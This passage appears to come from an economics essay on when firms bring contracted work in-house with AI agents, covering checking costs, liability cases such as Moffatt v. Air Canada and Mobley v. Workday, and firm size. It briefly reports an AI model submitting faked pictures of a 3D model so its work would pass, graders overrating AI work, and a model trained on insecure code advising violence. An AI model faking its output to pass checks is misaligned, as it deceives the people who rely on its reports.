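The cost of an attempt also matters when the work is long. If an attempt at an average project in the Remote Labor Index used the whole $150 that CAIS allowed Fable 5, and checking cost $60, the agent would have to succeed on 35% of projects to break even with hiring a $600 freelancer. Fable 5's 16.1% was too low for that, while Fable 5.2's 41.3% would be enough if it needed no larger budget. For a $200 project with the same costs, no success rate would be high enough, because the attempt and the check would together cost $210.

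A firm can limit the agent to the kinds of job it does well. Suppose the required rate is 64%, and the agent succeeds on 80% of one kind of job and 20% of another. If the firm has equal numbers of both, trying the agent on all of them loses an average of $70 per job, while using it only on the first kind saves an average of $80 per job. A benchmark's average score is little help in deciding which jobs to give the agent, and the length of the job is no help if the pattern in the Remote Labor Index is typical. The firm can find out which jobs suit the agent by running it on old ones and comparing the results with what its contractors delivered.

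### Who can do the checking

Firms could make checking cheaper by having another AI do it. CAIS tried this in July by calibrating automated graders on older models and then using them on newer ones. The graders ranked the models roughly in the right order but gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times the score that people gave it, and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. If a firm relied on such a grader for GPT-5.5's work, about two-thirds of the work it accepted would be unusable, and possibly more.

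新智元 says this is because grading is itself a hard task for an agent. The grader has to open a file in the right professional software, work with it and judge it as a client would. In one 3D modeling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of the finished object, and a grader could detect the fakery only by opening the model and examining its geometry. The critic agent did better in the same round. CAIS thought it helped turn extra spending into better work, which suggests that an AI reviewer can be good at finding things to improve but unreliable at deciding when the work is finished.

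*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents a theory of the whole economy based on the cost of checking AI work. In the model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of checking the result depends on people's time and experience, which grow slowly. Agents become able to do more work than people can afford to check. Checking then becomes the scarce input, and income shifts toward those who can check results and take responsibility for them.

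They also expect the supply of capable checkers to shrink. People learn to judge work by doing it as juniors, and agents take over junior work first. When experts correct an agent's mistakes, their corrections can become training data that reduces the need for experts. A firm may also use unchecked work because customers or the public will bear part of the harm from errors.

The theory implies that a firm's own expertise limits how much work it can bring in-house. A company with four lawyers on staff can check an agent's contract reviews, but one that has always relied on a law firm cannot, even if it uses the same model. The second company could pay an outside lawyer only to check the agent's reviews. If the lawyer charges $500 to write a review and $150 to check one, the company drafts its reviews in-house and still buys contracted labor, though less of it.

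Data on software development fit the idea that checking becomes the bottleneck. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) reviews 67 sources on AI coding tools. In activity records from more than 10,000 developers, a 98% increase in completed code changes came with a 91% increase in review time, and the organizations' overall software delivery did not improve. Firms whose developers write more code than their colleagues can review gain little from the extra code. The figures don't show that AI alone caused the extra review time, and the paper covers work published up to April 2026, before the current models.

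Better models complete more work from the same brief, as the Remote Labor Index shows, so Farrag seems to overstate the case in concluding that dependable AI-written software is limited by the quality of the specification rather than the ability of the model. But a specification can also be used to check the agent's work. One method Farrag describes turns a written specification into automatic tests, then plants deliberate errors to see whether the tests catch them. Across four fields, the tests caught between 86% and 100% of the planted errors.

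Such tests are the main exception to Catalini, Hui and Wu's argument, because a computer can do the verifying. In mathematics, it can do nearly all of it. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and its sister model took 30 hours to write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. No comparable program can check whether a logo suits a furniture shop or whether a contract omits a warranty the shop needs.

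Writing the criteria that people check an agent's work against also takes expertise. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* describes a test in which Upwork gave agents 322 jobs that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. Expert freelancers first wrote 5 to 20 acceptance criteria for each job, and an agent completed a job only if it met all the critical ones. As with an agent's other set-up costs, a firm recovers the cost of writing these criteria only if the work recurs.

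### Supervising teams of agents

Firms increasingly divide a job among several agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) found that teams can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. It traced much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on.

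In the furniture shop, one agent might write a product page, a second might collect the measurements and a third might publish the page. If the specification sheet gives a bunk bed an impossible weight limit, the first agent may rely on the second to have checked it, and the third may rely on both. A single agent doing all three steps would have no other agent's check to rely on.

Naming one agent as safety lead helped, and so did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the team. Both are cheap compared with having a person read everything. Letting the agents discuss their work in a group chat or criticize one another did not reliably help. These results may explain why the critic in the Remote Labor Index was useful, since finding faults was its only job.

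Srinivasan and colleagues studied unsafe behavior rather than ordinary mistakes, so the remedies may work less well for errors such as a wrong table height. Having a safety lead also doesn't remove the need for human checks, because AI reviewers can be too generous. If a firm relies on the agents' review of each other and cuts spending on its own checks from $60 to $20 per job, it saves $40. But if an error would cost $5,000, a rise of one percentage point in the chance of missing it would cost the firm $50 per job on average, more than it saved.

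### What makes a task cheap to hand over

The formula for the required success rate implies that four features of a task favor using an agent. A clear specification raises the agent's success rate. Quick checking lowers the cost of every attempt, including failed ones. When errors cost the firm little, it can tolerate missing some. Needing little unwritten knowledge of the client helps in all three ways, because anything missing from the brief is likely to be missing from the check as well.

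| Contracted task | Specification | Checking | Unnoticed errors | Unwritten knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard product descriptions | Clear | Minutes, against a data sheet | Usually returns or complaints | Little, unless the data are unreliable |
| A logo | Vague | Seconds | Cheap | Some, about the owner's taste |
| Review of a routine supply contract | Clear for standard clauses | An hour or more by a lawyer | Expensive | Some, about past disputes |
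| Payroll for a large workforce | Detailed, with many exceptions | Slow for unusual cases | Expensive | Much |

A strength in one column can make up for a weakness in another. Hardly anyone can specify a good logo in advance, but a business owner can reject a bad one in seconds. If an agent has a 20% chance of producing a logo the owner likes, ten independent attempts give an 89% chance that the owner will like at least one, and looking at all ten takes a minute or two. Logos were among the projects that agents could already complete when the Remote Labor Index came out. Making ten attempts would be impractical for contract reviews, because a lawyer would have to read them all.

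The share of labor worth replacing also depends on how many separate judgments a task requires. For image recognition, Li and colleagues find that it pays to replace most of the labor in tasks with few, simple parts, but only a limited share in complex tasks with many parts. They expect this to apply to other kinds of AI too. A task with more parts has more places where an error can go unnoticed, so the AI succeeds less often and its work costs more to check.

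Unwritten knowledge is the hardest of the four features to see from outside. Suppose the shop's freelancer knows that one manufacturer measures its tables without the legs. An agent copies the height from the specification sheet, and an employee checks it against the same sheet and approves the description. The shop would have rated the task clearly specified and quick to check, and would discover the missing knowledge only when customers began returning tables. It can lower that risk by asking the freelancer to write down such exceptions before the contract ends, but a freelancer who expects to lose the work has little reason to do this well unless the shop pays for it.

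## Who answers for what an agent does

Even a careful check misses some errors, and some of those errors hurt people outside the firm. If an error in a product description leads to a customer's injury, how much the furniture shop pays depends partly on whether a freelancer, an agency or the shop's own agent wrote the page. Liability is therefore one of the costs in the make-or-buy decision.

### Employees, contractors and software

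In the United States, England and other common-law countries, an employer usually has to pay for harm that an employee negligently causes at work, even if the employer chose and trained that employee well. This is called vicarious liability. A firm that hires an independent contractor usually does not have to pay for harm caused by the contractor's negligence.

The difference depends mainly on control, as it did in the English law that Coase used to test his theory. In *Algorithm as Agent*, an essay on AI hiring software, Chang (2026) finds the same test in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law. A firm meets this test if it has the right to control how someone works, even if it rarely uses that right.

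The contractor rule has exceptions. A firm answers for its own carelessness if it picks a contractor it should have known was incompetent, or gives bad instructions. Courts often hold it liable for unusually dangerous work too. Some duties are also non-delegable, which means the firm answers for the result even if it pays someone else to perform them. An American employer, for example, still owes its payroll taxes if the payroll company it hired fails to pay them.

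An AI agent is neither an employee nor a contractor, because the law does not recognize software as a person who can be careless or be sued. (In law, "agent" means a person or company that acts for someone else and under their control.) An injured customer therefore has to argue that the shop itself was careless in choosing, instructing or checking the software, or that the software was a defective product. A careful shop still pays when its employee makes a careless mistake, but if its AI agent makes the same mistake, the shop can argue that nobody was careless. Hadfield and Koh list how to rework the firm's legal boundary for AI agents among the questions that economists have overlooked.

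### One error in three arrangements

Suppose a manufacturer's data sheet lists a weight limit of 165 pounds for a top bunk, but the shop's product page lists 265. A customer who weighs 220 pounds relies on the page, the bunk collapses, and the injury costs $40,000.

The customer bought the bed from the shop and read the shop's page, so they would naturally sue the shop, whoever wrote the text. The contractor rule gives the shop little protection, because it published the figure as its own and had the data sheet to check it against. How the shop had the text written mostly affects how much it can recover from others afterward.

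In the table, the freelancer can pay only $5,000. The shop pays $90 a month for its AI model, and its contract limits any claim against the provider to a year's fees. The agency agreed in its contract to cover losses from its mistakes. The figures leave out legal fees and the shop's own insurance.

| Who wrote the page | Customer collects from the shop | Shop recovers | Shop's final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
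| Freelancer | $40,000 | $5,000 | $35,000 |
| In-house agent | $40,000 | $1,080 at most | $38,920 or more |
| Agency that uses an agent and has insurance | $40,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
| The same agency, but its insurer excludes AI and it can pay only $10,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |

The shop loses a good deal of protection if it replaces the insured agency with an in-house agent, but very little if it replaces the freelancer, who could never have paid for a serious injury.

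The contractor rule matters more when the harm happens away from the shop's own page. Suppose the shop hires a freelance researcher to collect its competitors' prices every morning, and the researcher's program sends so many requests to a small rival's website that the site goes down for a day, losing the rival $10,000 in sales. If the rival has a valid claim, it is against the researcher and normally not against the shop, unless the shop asked for that method or was careless in choosing the researcher. The same is true if the shop buys the prices from a data company whose AI agent caused the overload. But if the shop's own agent caused it, there is no contractor for the rival to claim against instead of the shop.

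This gives firms a reason to prefer contractors. A researcher who owns $2,000 cannot pay for $10,000 of harm, so he has no reason to charge a price that reflects the full amount. The rival bears the other $8,000. A shop that can pay the whole claim has to count the whole risk if it uses an in-house agent, so the contractor can look cheaper even if both would cause the same damage.

### Caps, indemnities and insurance

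Business contracts for AI models commonly limit the provider's total liability to roughly what the customer paid over the previous year, regardless of how much harm an error causes. If competition cuts the shop's AI bill from $90 a month to $30, the cap falls from $1,080 to $360, while the injury still costs $40,000.

Providers also offer indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses. These usually apply to claims that the model or its output infringed copyright or other intellectual property. If the shop's agent copied a rival's description, the provider might pay for the legal defense. It would not normally pay if the agent got a weight limit wrong.

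An outside supplier can offer more than this because it spreads the risk over many clients. Suppose an agency has 100 clients, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of a $40,000 claim in any year. The agency expects to pay out $20,000 a year, or $200 per client. A shop that does the work itself has the same average cost of $200 a year, but a single claim could close it. Klein and Wieczorek think mid-sized firms could sell this kind of accountability.

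But spreading the risk works only if the clients' losses are mostly independent. Human writers make different mistakes at different times, while a faulty update to one model can put the same mistake on every client's website at once. That risk is hard to insure, and some insurers have begun to exclude generative AI from ordinary business policies. An exclusion in the agency's policy can leave its promise nearly worthless, as in the last row of the table. An exclusion in the shop's own policy may leave the shop insured against a human writer's mistake but not against the same mistake by its agent.

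Baker Botts, a law firm, says companies that use AI should investigate their vendors, document how they use the system and divide responsibility clearly in contracts. A company bears this cost whether it contracts out the work or uses in-house agents. The $3,000-a-month shop will probably accept a large AI developer's standard terms, whereas a bank may be able to negotiate a higher liability cap.

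### The airline that disowned its chatbot

In the best-known decision on a company's AI mistake, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body, ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares in November 2022, on the day his grandmother died. It answered that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page on the airline's website with the correct policy, which did not allow applications after the trip.

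Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within the 90 days, and spent months corresponding with the airline. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused a partial refund. It told the tribunal that it could not be liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

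Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving inaccurate information to someone who reasonably relies on it. Air Canada itself had failed to take reasonable care that the chatbot's answers were accurate, so Rivers did not need to treat the chatbot as an employee. Customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

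The decision is a weak precedent. Business Law Today points out that the tribunal is not a court, and the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis, but expected many similar cases to follow. Air Canada also made the case easy to decide, because it gave no information about how its chatbot worked and relied on contract terms without producing them.

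Air Canada also did not say whether it built the chatbot or bought it from a supplier, so the decision does not record which. Under Rivers's reasoning, this would not have mattered to Moffatt, who was dealing with the airline's website either way. If the airline had bought the chatbot, however, it might have been able to ask the supplier to reimburse the $812.

### The vendor as its clients' agent

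In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in a federal court in California in February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a business software company, but none of the employers that had used its software to screen him. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, had applied for more than 100 jobs with these employers. All of them rejected him, often within minutes.

American employment discrimination law applies to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed claims that Workday's software had a disparate impact, meaning that it disadvantaged a protected group whether or not anyone intended it, but dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. She found it plausible that Workday was its clients' agent, because they had delegated to it their usual job of rejecting and advancing applicants. On the facts alleged, its software was "participating in the decisionmaking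 process" rather than mechanically applying each employer's criteria. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates.

One difficulty with this theory is that a legal agent must be under its client's control, and the employers could not inspect Workday's scoring rules or watch them operate. Chang argues that the employers kept the control that matters because they could switch features off, change the settings, audit the results, overrule a rejection or end the contract. They gave up the moment-to-moment screening, much as a client cannot direct a professional's every judgment. Chang would treat a vendor whose software scores applicants as an agent, but not a vendor that only supplies a searchable database. Chang's essay argues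 for liability, and courts may not adopt all of it.

In 2025, Lin let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim as a group. According to Chang, the group could be the largest of its kind ever, because Workday disclosed that it had processed about 1.1 billion applications. HR Dive reports that in January 2026 Workday argued that the age-discrimination statute doesn't allow job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims, a position two federal appeals courts have taken.

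On June 22, 2026, Lin ruled on the applicants' claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday wanted its liability to depend on whether its customers were liable. Lin rejected this and held that under California law a company that carries out regulated hiring work for an employer is directly liable for its own part in it. The ruling covers software that Workday runs from its California headquarters, even if the applicant and the job are in another state.

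None of these rulings found that the software discriminated. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the latest filings, from November 10. Workday asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to stop the other claims from proceeding for a class that could include millions. Workday says that recruiters at each employer, not Workday, made the hiring decisions, and that there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of those who joined. It adds that the applicants describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

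If the agent theory survives, vendors of AI screening will be directly liable, but the employers that buy it will remain liable too, because outsourcing screening doesn't exempt them from discrimination law. Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* warns of joint liability, disputes over which side must indemnify the other, and later claims against the employers. The court has already ordered Workday to hand over its customer list. A liable vendor will probably raise its price or ask clients to cover its losses, and either would reduce the advantage of buying. However, an employer that screens applicants with its own agent has no vendor to share the cost of claims.

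### California's rule on autonomous AI

A California statute would now bar Air Canada's argument. AB 316, which has applied since January 1, 2026, covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46* (Public.Law), such a defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill's author was thinking of chatbots that encouraged children to harm themselves, according to *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025), but the wording applies equally to a furniture shop's agent.

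The statute removes one defense but does not make anyone automatically liable. The injured customer still has to prove the claim. The shop may still argue that its page did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen the error, or that someone else, such as a manufacturer whose data sheet was wrong, was more at fault.

Foreseeability will probably cause the most argument, because even developers cannot fully predict what agents will do. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write insecure code, and the model then advised a user who was unhappy with their spouse to hire an assassin. A firm could use such results to argue that nobody could have foreseen its agent's behavior. The customer could reply that the firm knew agents were unpredictable and should have checked this one more carefully. The customer's argument should get stronger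 as these examples become better known.

### European product liability

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The original cutoff was December 9, but a correction published in May 2026 moved it a day earlier. Member states have to put the rules into national law by December 9, 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

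The directive counts software as a product, so a person it injures has to prove only a defect, the damage and the causal link between them, not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.

The directive counts a company as a manufacturer if it develops a product for its own use. A shop that builds its own customer-service agent could be the agent's manufacturer. If the shop subscribes to a finished agent, the software company is the manufacturer, unless the shop substantially modifies the agent outside that company's control. A modification is substantial if it changes the agent's purpose or performance in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a danger. National safety rules may set a different test. It is unclear whether writing a few pages of instructions for a rented model counts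 as developing a product, or whether bad advice from an agent makes the software itself defective. Still, the directive gives firms some reason to prefer a finished agent to one they assemble themselves.

Who wrote the bunk bed's page hardly matters, because the bed is a product too, and its presentation and labeling help determine whether it is defective. If the shop sells the bed under its own brand, it counts as the manufacturer. If the bed carries another company's brand, the shop is a distributor and is normally liable only if it fails to name the responsible company or its own supplier within a month of the customer's request.

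Two or more companies can each be liable to the customer for the whole amount, and no contract can limit what the customer may claim from them. The companies can still divide the cost between themselves. A firm that builds a small developer's software into its own product can agree in advance not to seek repayment from that developer. A small developer may insist on this, and the firm then bears the risk of defects in the developer's software without having brought any work in-house.

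The directive does not cover most of the mistakes that agents make in office work. Only people can claim under it, not companies, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or loss of data that isn't used for work. Moffatt would have received nothing under it, because overpaying for a ticket is a purely financial loss. So is the loss from a missed warranty in a supply contract or a payment to the wrong supplier. Contract law and ordinary negligence law still govern these losses.

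### The AI Act's duties on users

The EU's AI Act regulates how firms use AI, whether or not it harms anyone. Under the act, a firm that uses an AI system under its own authority is a deployer. For systems the act classifies as high-risk, the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people with the authority to oversee the system, and make sure any input data they control is relevant and representative. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears dangerous, report serious incidents, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Deployers must tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them, and employers must inform affected workers.

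These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and several other fields. The law firm COBALT notes that the act's transparency rules, which include making sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, still took effect on August 2.

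| Rule | Applies from | Work it affects | What changes for a firm with an in-house agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | January 1, 2026 | Any | It cannot blame the agent's autonomy |
| AI Act, transparency | August 2, 2026 | Mainly customer contact and published content | People must know they are dealing with AI |
| Product Liability Directive | Products new after December 8, 2026 | Work that can injure people or damage their property | It may count as the agent's manufacturer |
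| AI Act, duties on deployers | December 2, 2027 | Hiring, credit and other high-risk uses | It must oversee and monitor the agent and keep its logs |

Screening job applicants is a high-risk use, unlike writing product descriptions. If the furniture shop hires a recruitment agency that chooses and runs its own screening system, the agency will normally be the deployer. If the shop instead screens applicants with its own agent, it takes on the deployer's duties. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, stresses that an organization chart does not prove human oversight. A firm needs a named reviewer with authority to decide, a rule for when that person steps in, and a record of what happens when the system goes wrong. Most of this costs about the same for 20 applicants as for 2,000, so it raises the fixed cost of in-house work and favors using a specialist at firms that seldom hire.

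### The party that can defend the work

Liability rules determine who pays after something goes wrong, but many buyers also want to know beforehand that someone will be able to justify the work to a court, a regulator or an angry client. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, argue that the party that does a task may not be the one that can defend the result, and that AI agents make this more common. They distinguish the interface boundary, where people start a task and software routes its parts, from the accountability boundary, where evidence, review, sign-off and responsibility lie. Agents can move the interface boundary cheaply without moving the accountability boundary.

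*When Firms Will Replace Contracted Human Labor with In-House AI Agents* uses the term "accountability assets" for whatever makes a result defensible, such as records of where each figure came from, a review procedure, or a qualified person's signature. It argues that an adequate answer somebody can defend may be worth more to a company than an excellent one nobody can.

The prediction depends on the same two conditions as the advice to vendors. Firms can buy a task, such as extracting data from documents, as a separate component if verification is cheap and responsibility transfers easily. When either condition fails, as with an auditor's sign-off, evidence and review stay with the organization that answers for the result. Many services combine both kinds of work. In legal work, an agent from almost any source can prepare a draft, but one accountable organization controls what it files.

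Checking costs are therefore not the only thing that decides which work moves inside. Even if the furniture chain's four lawyers could check an agent's contract reviews well, a bank that lends to the chain may still want an outside firm's opinion, because it wants someone independent to rely on and, if necessary, to sue. The law often requires auditors to be independent, and a publicly traded company cannot sign off on its own accounts however good its agents are. The chain can have an agent match invoices to payments and assemble the evidence, which should reduce the auditor's hours, but an outside auditor must still provide the signature.

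The theory also explains how a firm can remain responsible for work it has outsourced. If an agent sends a payroll question to one outside service and a tax calculation to another, the employer still has to explain the payslip to the worker and the tax authority, but may have no record of how either service reached its answer. A single payroll company that handles everything can at least produce one set of records.

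Hydari and Muzaffar illustrate their argument with examples from fields such as law, auditing and procurement, but have not tested it on data. They also largely take the need for accountability as given, although it can change. Responsibility for an AI's contract reviews would become much easier to transfer if an insurer agreed to cover reviews that no person had checked, at a known premium, and harder if a regulator required a named reviewer.

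### How liability shifts the threshold

The threshold rule can include these costs. In the contract review example, the law firm had cut its price to $200 per review, and the chain could do each review itself for $50. To that $50, the chain would add the average loss per review it would bear from errors, such as a missed warranty, after any payment from a supplier or insurer.

| Situation | Fixed cost | Outside price | Chain's expected loss per review: inside / bought | Threshold |
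|---|---|---|---|---|
| No losses from errors | $45,000 | $200 | $0 / $0 | 300 |
| Law firm covers most losses | $45,000 | $200 | $60 / $10 | 450 |
| Law firm covers most losses and charges for it | $45,000 | $240 | $60 / $10 | 321 |
| Law firm's promise is worthless | $45,000 | $200 | $60 / $60 | 300 |
| Worthless promise, and the chain catches errors sooner inside | $45,000 | $200 | $30 / $60 | 250 |
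| The same, but oversight and records cost $15,000 a year | $60,000 | $200 | $30 / $60 | 333 |

A supplier's willingness to accept liability keeps work outside the client firm only to the extent that the supplier can bear the risk more cheaply than the client. The law firm in the table assumes $50 of expected loss per review, but if it charges $40 for this, most of its advantage disappears. Law and accounting firms can probably bear the risk more cheaply than their clients because they have long carried liability insurance and can prevent some errors through experience. It is doubtful that a small agency can do so if it rents the same model as its client and its insurance policy excludes AI.

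The case for bringing work in-house depends on records, because a firm that runs its own agent can keep the instructions, the model version, the source documents and the name of the person who approved each result. Air Canada lost partly because it produced little evidence. Under the European directive, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to rebut this. When a firm buys finished work, its supplier may have kept no records or may refuse to release them. The firm can ask for access in the contract, but a small client has little power to insist.

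Keeping records helps a firm only if it also checks its agents' work carefully. If the shop's logs show that an employee approved 400 product pages in an hour, the customer whose bunk bed collapsed has strong evidence that the employee didn't check them properly.

For much routine work, liability costs too little to change the decision. If one description in 100,000 led to a $40,000 injury, the average cost would be $0.40 per description, against the $15 that the shop used to pay its freelancer. Even a supplier that accepted the entire risk could charge only $0.40 more per description. Hiring is different because one bad screening rule can affect thousands of applicants and lead to a single lawsuit on behalf of them all.

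## Firm size and market concentration

An in-house agent costs less per task the more work it handles, which favors large firms. But bringing contracted work in-house doesn't necessarily make firms bigger or leave fewer of them. A firm's size can mean its number of employees, its sales or the range of activities it carries out itself, and agents can increase some of these while reducing others.

Suppose the furniture shop has grown to 40 employees and $10 million in sales. It spends $6.6 million a year on furniture, rent and shipping, and another $400,000 on outside writers, photo editors and customer support. It then gives this outside work to in-house agents that cost $60,000 a year in model fees. Existing staff check the results, and two people who managed the contractors leave.

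| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 40 | 38 |
| Sales | $10 million | $10 million |
| Activities the shop does itself | 6 | 9 |
| Purchases from other firms | $7 million | $6.66 million |
| Value added (sales minus purchases) | $3 million | $3.34 million |

The shop has shrunk by one measure, stayed the same by another and grown by the rest. Economists often use value added to judge how much of the work a firm does itself, but value added can also rise when suppliers charge less. If the suppliers had used AI to cut their combined bill from $400,000 to $60,000, the shop's value added would have risen by the same amount without any work moving in-house.

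Concentration depends on sales, so the shop's decision leaves furniture retailing as concentrated as before unless the shop uses its savings to lower prices and win customers from rivals.

### Ownership and local knowledge

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that powerful AI will lead to larger firms and more concentrated industries. Hayek observed that useful information is scattered among many people, and he favored leaving decisions to them because they often can't put what they know into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask what happens once AI can record that knowledge.

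Their model extends Grossman and Hart's theory of ownership, in which people put in effort that no contract covers and bargain later, to two café managers and a headquarters. A manager might, for example, put effort into learning what a neighborhood likes to eat. There are three firms if the managers own their cafés, but one firm with two employees if headquarters owns both, so the choice of owner also sets the firm boundary.

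The bargaining rule gives each party its average contribution over the six orders in which the three could arrive. In two of them, a manager arrives last and completes the whole business, which is worth the same whoever owns the cafés. In one, the manager joins headquarters before the other manager arrives. In the remaining three, headquarters hasn't arrived yet, so the manager contributes only what he or she owns.

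Let v be the value of a manager's extra effort when the manager and headquarters run that one café together. The symbol α, for local autonomy, is the share of v that the manager could still produce without headquarters. The symbol λ, the coordination multiplier, is how many times more the effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés jointly. Leaving out the part that ownership doesn't affect, the manager's reward for extra effort is

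- v/6 + αv/2 if the manager owns the café,
- λv/6 if headquarters owns both.

The reward is larger under headquarters when λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters itself always has at least as much reason to make an effort when it owns both cafés, so this condition guarantees that central ownership is better. Central ownership can also be better when the condition fails, if headquarters' extra effort outweighs the managers' reduced effort.

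For example, if v is $60 and α is 0.2, λ has to exceed 1.6. A manager who owns the café gets $10 + $6 = $16 for the extra effort. If joint purchasing and shared staff double the value of that effort, λ is 2, the manager's reward under headquarters is $20, and one firm does better than three. If λ is 1.5, the reward is $15 and the managers try less hard than they would as owners.

The result changes if only the second café's manager knows what its customers want and none of that knowledge is written down. Headquarters then can't run that café without its manager, even if it owns the ovens, so it has nothing to coordinate until both managers are present. The multiplier no longer applies, and the first manager's reward under headquarters falls to $10, compared with $16 as an owner. Local ownership is then better for any value of λ. AI that records each manager's knowledge restores the multiplier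 and makes central ownership possible again.

Computers helped headquarters make some decisions for individual stores long before AI agents existed. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used an expert system to tell each store when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores by satellite in 1987, and its central managers then decided what each store would stock.

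The furniture shop's freelancer, who knows which manufacturer's measurements to distrust, is in much the same position as a café manager. If an agent learns this from the file of past corrections, the shop can use the knowledge without the freelancer. But the model doesn't cover how headquarters gets the knowledge, and a freelancer has little reason to hand it over.

Headquarters also has to be able to use what it learns. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to N managers and a headquarters that can process information about only K of them. If the managers are alike, the sufficient condition becomes

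λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés, α at 0.2 and a headquarters that can keep track of five, the multiplier λ has to exceed about 2.5. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all ten, λ only has to exceed about 1.24. The extension assumes λ stays the same however many cafés headquarters coordinates, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge is a strong assumption. They also don't estimate λ or α for any real industry, so the model indicates the direction of the effect but not its size.

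### Reasons for decisions to stay local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several forces that work against centralization. AI trained on past records handles common cases well but can fail on rare ones, where a person on the spot may know better. Some decisions have to happen faster than a signal can travel to the center and back. Contracts between machines will still leave things out, so whoever is closest to the situation may need the right to decide. Laws on mergers, data and professional licensing, and people's wish to have a human judge or therapist, can also keep decisions dispersed. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of these forces to affect a shrinking part of the economy as AI improves, though not necessarily during the transition.

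In a published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb questions where the unwritten knowledge is. A café franchise already gives its local managers a manual of standard procedures, while headquarters holds the hard-to-copy skills in marketing and supply chains. If AI makes those skills available to anyone, a restaurant owner can forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI can have this effect, but think central ownership will still prevail wherever coordination matters enough.

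Goldfarb adds that AI is spreading quickly and lets individuals do work that used to take whole departments. Platforms such as Shopify show that a central company can supply logistics, payments and analytics while thousands of independent sellers make the business decisions.

In both arguments, firms bring some contracted work in-house, but the effect on market concentration differs. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument, a chain absorbs independent cafés and the industry becomes more concentrated. In Goldfarb's, a small restaurant does its own forecasting instead of paying a franchise or a consultant, so it takes on a wider range of tasks while the industry becomes less concentrated. A rise in in-house work is therefore not evidence of growing concentration.

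Sam Altman expects AI to produce one-person companies worth a billion dollars. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present this as a possible next step in centralization, while Goldfarb says it could equally be radical decentralization. By the three measures, such a company would have one employee, large sales and a very wide range. An industry of a thousand such companies would not be concentrated. In an early experiment that fell well short of this, Anthropic let a model make the key decisions for a small online shop in 2025, and the shop lost money after some very bad choices.

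### Whether one firm could do everything

Hadfield and Koh return to Coase's question of why one big firm doesn't produce everything. They argue that many of the usual limits on firm size come from human nature. People communicate slowly, know things they can't explain and often prefer not to work. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly and might never shirk. If they coordinate better than people, the limits on firm size loosen.

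In-house AI agents could benefit a firm through both scale and scope. As agents work, they produce data that can improve them, and a firm with many agents can copy each improvement to all of them at once. An agent that learns one business may also perform well in another, and lower coordination costs let one company maintain many unrelated skills. In a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, a gradual fall in coordination costs eventually causes a sudden change from many specialized firms to a few that operate across many industries.

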